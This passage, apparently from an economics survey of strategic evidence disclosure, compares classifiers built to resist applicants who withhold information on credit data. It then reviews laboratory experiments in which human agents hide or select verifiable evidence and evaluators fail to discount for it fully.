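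MINCUT treats the problem as dividing a network in two. Each possible application goes on the "accept" or the "reject" side, with a penalty equal to the mistakes this causes. Accepting an application while rejecting a fuller version of it carries an infinite penalty. A standard algorithm then finds the division with the lowest total penalty, which is the best possible classifier if the college knows the whole population. With many features and limited data, however, almost no new application matches one in the data.

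**Hill-climbing** combines several small classifiers, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who is missing any of them. An applicant gets in if any one classifier accepts him, so having an extra feature never hurts him. The method trains each classifier on the applicants whom all the others reject, and repeats this until the results stop improving. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier can be written as a combination of this form.

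**Incentive-compatible logistic regression** adds up weighted features, as ordinary logistic regression does, but allows no negative values or weights. A missing feature counts as zero, so withholding one never raises the score. If a low value is favorable, as with debt, the method can divide the feature into ranges and give "low debt" its own positive weight.

The tests of these methods used credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad cases, so guessing would be right half the time. In each dataset, 20% of the values were deleted at random to imitate data that are missing but not withheld strategically. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the classifiers could use all the features, with continuous ones divided into ranges.

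| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, nobody withholds | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Ordinary logistic regression, applicants withhold | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Incentive-compatible logistic regression | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Hill-climbing, four selected features | 79.4 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| Hill-climbing, one or two features per classifier | 78.2 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
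| MINCUT | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

The ordinary method replaces a missing value with a typical one, much as a trusting evaluator does. Applicants therefore hide any value that would hurt them more than the typical one, and in the data from Poland and Taiwan this makes the classifier no better than chance. The incentive-compatible version is at most three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method is when all applicants are honest. MINCUT fails here because there are too many features. With only four, it was about as accurate as hill-climbing.

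The hill-climbing version with one or two features per classifier would also work under a capacity limit of two features, because an applicant it accepts needs to show only the features that one of its classifiers uses. In these data, it does about two to five percentage points worse than the incentive-compatible regression on all features. Real credit records therefore look very different from the coin-toss prior, under which any two covariates out of many would reveal almost nothing.

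These tests date from January 2021, and newer learning methods might raise the scores, but the condition for truthfulness is the same however a classifier learns. The tested methods need honest training data, which a lender may not have if earlier applicants were already hiding information from its old classifier. They can also hurt people who have little to show, such as immigrants without a credit history, because a lender that accepted applicants without a record would also have to accept anyone who hid a bad one.

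## What people do in disclosure experiments

Three laboratory experiments measure how strategically people read disclosures. In each, students play the agent or the evaluator for money over dozens of rounds. The evidence is verifiable, and the agent earns more when the evaluator reports a higher number.

### One secret number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling prediction in a very simple form. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the agent, who could reveal it or stay silent. The evaluator then guessed the number to the nearest half and earned more the closer her guess was. If unravelling were complete, agents would hide only 1s.

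In the main sample, 324 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory each played 45 rounds with changing partners. One group kept the same roles throughout and never learned the results of the rounds. A second group switched roles at random, also without feedback. A third group switched roles and saw the true number and the guess after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
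|---|---|---|---|
| People | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Agents who revealed a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Agents who revealed a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Agents who revealed a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Agents who revealed a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Agents who revealed a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

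Unravelling was only partial. Nearly everyone revealed a 4 or a 5, while most agents without feedback hid a 2. Jin and colleagues calculate that hiding a 2 was the better choice, because evaluators guessed too high after silence, but the advantage was small. With fixed roles, the average guess was 2.24 after silence and 2.20 after a revealed 2, since some evaluators were generous to agents who revealed a low number. The advantage of hiding a 1 was much larger, because the average guess after a revealed 1 was only 1.25.

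An evaluator who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. One who knew how these agents behaved would have guessed about 1.7. The guesses of people without feedback were about 60% of the way from 3 to 1.7.

After the last round, participants estimated what the other side had done. Agents with fixed roles thought evaluators had guessed 2.27 on average when an agent stayed silent, which was almost exactly right. Evaluators were less accurate. They knew almost nobody revealed a 1, but they thought only 27% of agents with a 2 had revealed it, when 42% had. They also underestimated how often agents revealed a 3. Hidden 2s and 3s were therefore rarer than evaluators believed. Switching roles didn't correct this, so people who had hidden low numbers could still be too trusting when somebody else was silent.

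Jin and colleagues looked for other explanations for why evaluators guess too high after silence. When they made the stakes ten times higher, evaluators still lost about 9% of what they could have earned, compared with 10.5% at the original stakes. With ten possible numbers instead of five, the average guess after silence was 3.42 and the average hidden number was 2.62. Risk aversion could explain very little, because by their calculation even a clearly risk-averse evaluator should raise her guess only from 1.62 to 1.67. Their online appendix reports a repetition with 212 people at New York University, whose average guess was 2.08 when the average hidden number was 1.63. They also tested whether evaluators guessed high out of kindness to silent agents. Guesses did not fall when they no longer affected anyone else's pay, although only 26 people took this test.

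### What feedback teaches

Feedback after every round nearly eliminated the error. In the last 15 rounds, evaluators with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, close to the hidden numbers' average of 1.46. Those who learned they had guessed too high lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.4 to 0.5 more than evaluators without feedback did. Jin and colleagues describe the behaviour as converging to the unravelling equilibrium. Convergence was incomplete, since agents who drew a 2 in the last five rounds still hid it 12 times out of 36.

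Statistics about other people's behaviour helped much less. After round 45, everyone in the two groups with changing roles saw how often agents in their session had revealed each number, and then played five more rounds. When an agent stayed silent, the people who had been playing without feedback guessed 2.13 before seeing these figures and 2.17 afterwards.

Even the evaluators who learned to guess well seem not to have learned why the lower guess was right. When asked at the end, people in the feedback group thought that agents had revealed 32% of the 2s, but the true figure was 50%. They may have learned to guess about 1.5 when an agent stayed silent without changing their beliefs about which agents stay silent. If so, what they learned might not carry over to a new kind of evidence. Jin and colleagues did not pay for accurate answers to the question about the 2s, however, so the participants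 may not have thought hard about it.

### Two numbers instead of one

An evaluator might be more suspicious of a withheld fact when the agent reveals another fact than when the agent reveals nothing. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played nearly the same game as before, with one number. For the other half, the computer drew two independent numbers, and the agent could reveal both, either one or neither. The evaluator guessed each number separately, and one of the two guesses, picked at random, determined the pay. Everyone played 50 rounds in a fixed role without feedback.

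| Number | Revealed when the agent had one number | Revealed when he had two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 1 and 2 together | 16.5% | 33.4% |
| All numbers | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Agents with two numbers were twice as likely to reveal a low number as agents with one. They were much less likely to reveal a 2 or a 3 if their other number was a 1, so they didn't treat the two separately. Among agents with one number, 57% revealed it. Among those with two, 47% revealed both and another 37% revealed just one, usually the higher. In equilibrium, an agent who reveals just one of two numbers can only be hiding a 1, but in about half of these cases the hidden number was higher.

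In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also paid both sides for accurately stating their beliefs. They asked each person about a different pair's round, so no agent could make the question easier by changing what he showed. The answers help explain why agents revealed more.

| Average for a hidden number | Agent had one number | Agent had two and hid both | Agent had two and hid one |
|---|---|---|---|
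| True value | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Value that evaluators believed | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| Guess that evaluators made | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Guess that agents expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |

Agents expected that hiding one number while revealing another would make evaluators more suspicious, so they hid less. But evaluators did not become more suspicious. They guessed higher with two numbers than with one, and they hardly distinguished between an agent who hid both numbers and an agent who hid one. Even when an agent had revealed a 1 or a 2, evaluators thought his hidden number could well be higher. Agents who revealed their 2s gave up money, because evaluators' guesses averaged 2.15 for a revealed 2 and 2.58 for a hidden number.

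Farina and Leccese describe the guesses after silence as close to 3, the average of all the numbers. Their figures are 2.25 and 2.58, so evaluators were more sceptical than that description suggests, though still not sceptical enough. The size of the error is a little uncertain because evaluators could guess only whole numbers. Given what agents hid, the most profitable guess was 2 in both versions of the game, so an evaluator who always guessed 2 made no mistake, even though the average hidden number was below 2.

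With 30 evaluators in each version, the evidence that a second number makes people more trusting is modest. The difference in guesses is significant at the 5% level, and the difference in stated beliefs only at the 10% level. But the evaluators showed no sign of the extra scepticism the agents expected.

### Choosing which evidence to show

Agents in these two experiments always had room to show all their good evidence. Farina and colleagues limited that room when they tested the model in which an agent shows up to K of his N signals. (Agata Farina is an author of both studies.) They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The agent saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D.

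| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The agent could show up to K of the balls, and the evaluator then stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the urn was red. The agent earned one point for each percentage point the evaluator stated, while the evaluator earned more on average for accurate answers. The six treatments combined K equal to 1 or 3 with N equal to K, 10 or 50. Each student played 30 rounds of one treatment in one role, with feedback after every round. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

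Agents who had room for all their balls showed about two thirds of them, 66% when K was 1 and 63% when K was 3. Hiding a D is harmless because the evaluator should read a missing ball as a D. But agents would have shown 78% and 73% if they had hidden every D and nothing else, so they also hid some better balls. Agents with 10 or 50 balls used between 95% and 100% of their capacity and relied on selecting which balls to show. If an A counts as 4 and a D or a missing ball as 1, agents with K = 1 showed an average grade of 2.31 when they had one ball and 3.63 when they had ten. Balls shown at random would have averaged 2.5.

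The next table compares three correlations with the colour of the urn. The first is what the theory predicts for the balls the computer drew. The second is what an ideal evaluator could have achieved if she had known how agents in her treatment behaved. The third is what the real evaluators achieved.

| K | N | Predicted | Ideal evaluator, real agents | Real evaluators, real agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
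| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The real evaluators did worse than the ideal evaluator in every treatment. When agents showed three balls, they revealed more information if they had ten to choose from than if they had only three, as the theory predicts, but the evaluators made little use of the extra information.

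The agents departed most from the theory when they had 50 balls. The theory predicts that the evaluator learns little in that case, but an ideal evaluator could have learned a good deal, because some agents didn't show their best balls when the urn was yellow.

### Agents who avoid misleading the evaluator

Farina and colleagues measured how far each agent's disclosures fell short of the best he could have shown, separately for red and yellow urns. An algorithm then sorted the agents into three groups. The largest group behaved much as the theory predicts. A smaller group, which the researchers call "deception-averse", showed its best balls when the urn was red but often its worst when the urn was yellow. The third group contained everyone else.

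| | K = 3, N = 10 | K = 3, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents close to the theory | 58% | 71% |
| Their average points | 60 | 65 |
| Share of deception-averse agents | 9% | 17% |
| Their average points | 32 | 51 |

These agents had nothing to gain from their restraint, which reduced their payoff by 14 points a round with 50 balls and 28 with ten. In the 50-ball treatment, an ideal evaluator would have reached a correlation of 0.90 if they had dealt only with these agents, compared with 0.48 if they had dealt only with the largest group. The agents' motive is inferred from what they showed, but a similar pattern appeared in every treatment and when Farina and colleagues changed the method of grouping.

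In cheap-talk experiments, agents usually reveal more than the theory predicts, and researchers have explained this by a dislike of lying. The urn experiment suggests that some people also dislike misleading others with true facts. Earlier disclosure experiments could hardly have detected this, because the theory predicted that everyone would reveal everything, so agents could depart from it only by revealing less.

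### How evaluators read selected evidence

Evaluators realised that selection matters. When an agent had only one ball and showed an A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82%, exactly what Bayes' rule gives. When he had chosen the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. The right answer would have been 50% if every agent had shown his best ball, but it was somewhat higher because the deception-averse agents often didn't show an A from a yellow urn.

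As N rose, evaluators became more sceptical of equally good-looking evidence, but their evaluations fell by only 64% to 80% as much as they should have, depending on the treatment. The table shows how many points too high their evaluations were, out of 100, given how agents actually behaved.

| What the evaluator saw | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All the balls the agent had | 5.0 | −3.3 |
| No balls, from an agent who could have shown them all | 9.9 | 14.6 |
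| K balls chosen from 10 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| K balls chosen from 50 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

The −3.3 and the 4.7 are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Evaluators read complete evidence fairly well, and made errors of similar size about silence and about selected evidence. Selected evidence did more damage overall because it was far more common. With K = 1, evaluators faced silence in about a third of rounds when the agent had one ball, but selected evidence in nearly every round when he had 10 or 50.

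These errors persisted despite feedback, although feedback had almost removed the error in the game with one secret number. One likely reason is that the feedback here was harder to learn from. In that game, an evaluator who guesses 2.5 after silence and then sees a 1 knows how far off she was. Here, an evaluator who says 60 when the right answer is 50 sees only whether the urn was red or yellow. After 30 rounds, the share of red urns she has seen has a standard error of about nine percentage points, nearly as large as her mistake. Employers may face a similar problem, since they can learn little from one bad hire about how much to discount a good reference.

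### What mandatory disclosure would change

Farina and colleagues find that requiring every agent to show exactly K signals would change little when N is 10 or 50, as the theory suggested. Such a rule is an obvious remedy if evaluators are too trusting of agents who withhold signals.

When N equals K, the rule has more effect. It stops agents from hiding bad balls, but it also stops deception-averse agents from withholding a good ball that would give the wrong impression. For an ideal evaluator, the harm slightly outweighs the benefit. Forced disclosure would lower her correlation from 0.46 to 0.44 when K is 1, and from 0.73 to 0.69 when K is 3.

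Real evaluators might still benefit, since they interpret complete evidence better than they interpret silence. To estimate any benefit for K = N = 1, Farina and colleagues simulated the game with three groups of agents. Of these agents, 55% behaved much as the theory predicts, 18% were deception-averse and 27% were in between. The simulation drew evaluations at random from distributions fitted to the data.

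| Simulation with one ball | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Agents may stay silent | 0.32 |
| Agents must show the ball, evaluators react to each letter as before | 0.32 |
| Agents must show the ball, evaluators' average reaction to each letter becomes correct | 0.34 |

The first figure is close to the 0.31 in the real data. Forcing disclosure therefore adds between 0 and 0.02. An ideal evaluator who always saw the ball would reach 0.44, so the random scatter in people's answers lowers the figure far more than silence does. The estimate also depends on how common deception-averse agents are, and the rule would look better if there were fewer of them.

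The same data give some evidence about rules against selection. Letting agents with ten balls show three instead of one raised the real evaluators' correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. For agents with 50 balls, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for more evidence seems to help only when it forces the agent to show less flattering evidence, and an agent with 50 balls can usually find three As in either urn.

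An employer can also name the facts she wants, which resembles reducing N. Among agents who could show three balls, the correlation was 0.59 when they had only three, 0.62 when they had ten, and 0.15 when they had 50. Naming the facts therefore helps most when agents would otherwise have very many to choose from.

### How much of the face-value gain remains

The evaluators in all three experiments fell between the two readings. How much agents gain from this can be worked out from the published averages. In the number games, a trusting evaluator guesses 3 for any hidden number, and a fully informed strategic one guesses the true average of the hidden numbers. The share of the face-value gain that agents keep is therefore

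(average guess − average hidden number) / (3 − average hidden number).

In the urn game with K = 1, a trusting evaluator would answer 82 for an A, 56 for a B, 44 for a C and 18 for a D. Given the average grade of the balls that agents showed when N was 10 or 50, her answers would have averaged between 72 and 75, whatever the exact mix of letters. The correct average is about 50 because half the urns are red, so her average error would have been 22 to 25 points. The real evaluators' average error was 11.7 points when N was 10 and 10.0 when N was 50.

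| Game | Share of the face-value gain that agents kept |
|---|---|
| One number, no feedback (Jin and colleagues) | 40% |
| One number, feedback, all rounds (Jin and colleagues) | 16% |
| One number, feedback, last 15 rounds (Jin and colleagues) | 2% |
| One number, no feedback (Farina and Leccese) | 38% |
| Two numbers, no feedback (Farina and Leccese) | 63% |
| One ball out of 10, feedback (Farina and colleagues) | about 50% |
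| One ball out of 50, feedback (Farina and colleagues) | about 44% |

These shares are rough. For example, the figures from Farina and Leccese's experiment fall to 25% and 58% if the whole-number guess of 2 counts as correct. Still, unless people received clear feedback, agents kept between a quarter and two thirds of what they would have gained from a fully trusting evaluator.

The agents' gains and losses therefore no longer cancel out. In the urn game, agents as a group got 5 to 12 points more than the evidence justified, depending on the treatment, and the evaluators were less accurate as a result. An agent who is honest about weak evidence can still lose relative to the others, as the deception-averse agents did.

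An average between the two readings may arise because each evaluator corrects halfway, or because some trust completely while others correct in full. Farina and colleagues show that the second explanation, with the same share of trusting evaluators in every treatment, can account for the pattern of errors in their data. It also fits the two-number experiment, where most guesses after silence were either 3, the face-value answer, or 2, the best answer.

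The difference matters to an agent who needs to pass a threshold. In the interview example, a trusting employer gives a rating of 7 to the applicant who only climbs, and a strategic employer gives him a 4. Suppose employers hire anyone they rate at 6 or more. If every employer corrects halfway, they all rate him at 5.5 and nobody hires him. If half are trusting and half are strategic, the average rating is still 5.5, but the trusting half hire him.

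In all three experiments, everybody knows which evidence is favorable. A 5 is better than a 1 and an A is better than a B, so the agent knows which facts will help him and the evaluator knows which facts are good news. None of the experiments tests covariates whose meaning the agent doesn't know, which is the case that Iakovlev and Liang's main theorem covers. They also don't test a type that depends on combinations of facts. In that case, a strategic evaluator would have to work out which of many possible lists would lead an agent to mention climbing rather than reading. People who were too trusting about a single missing number may find that even harder.
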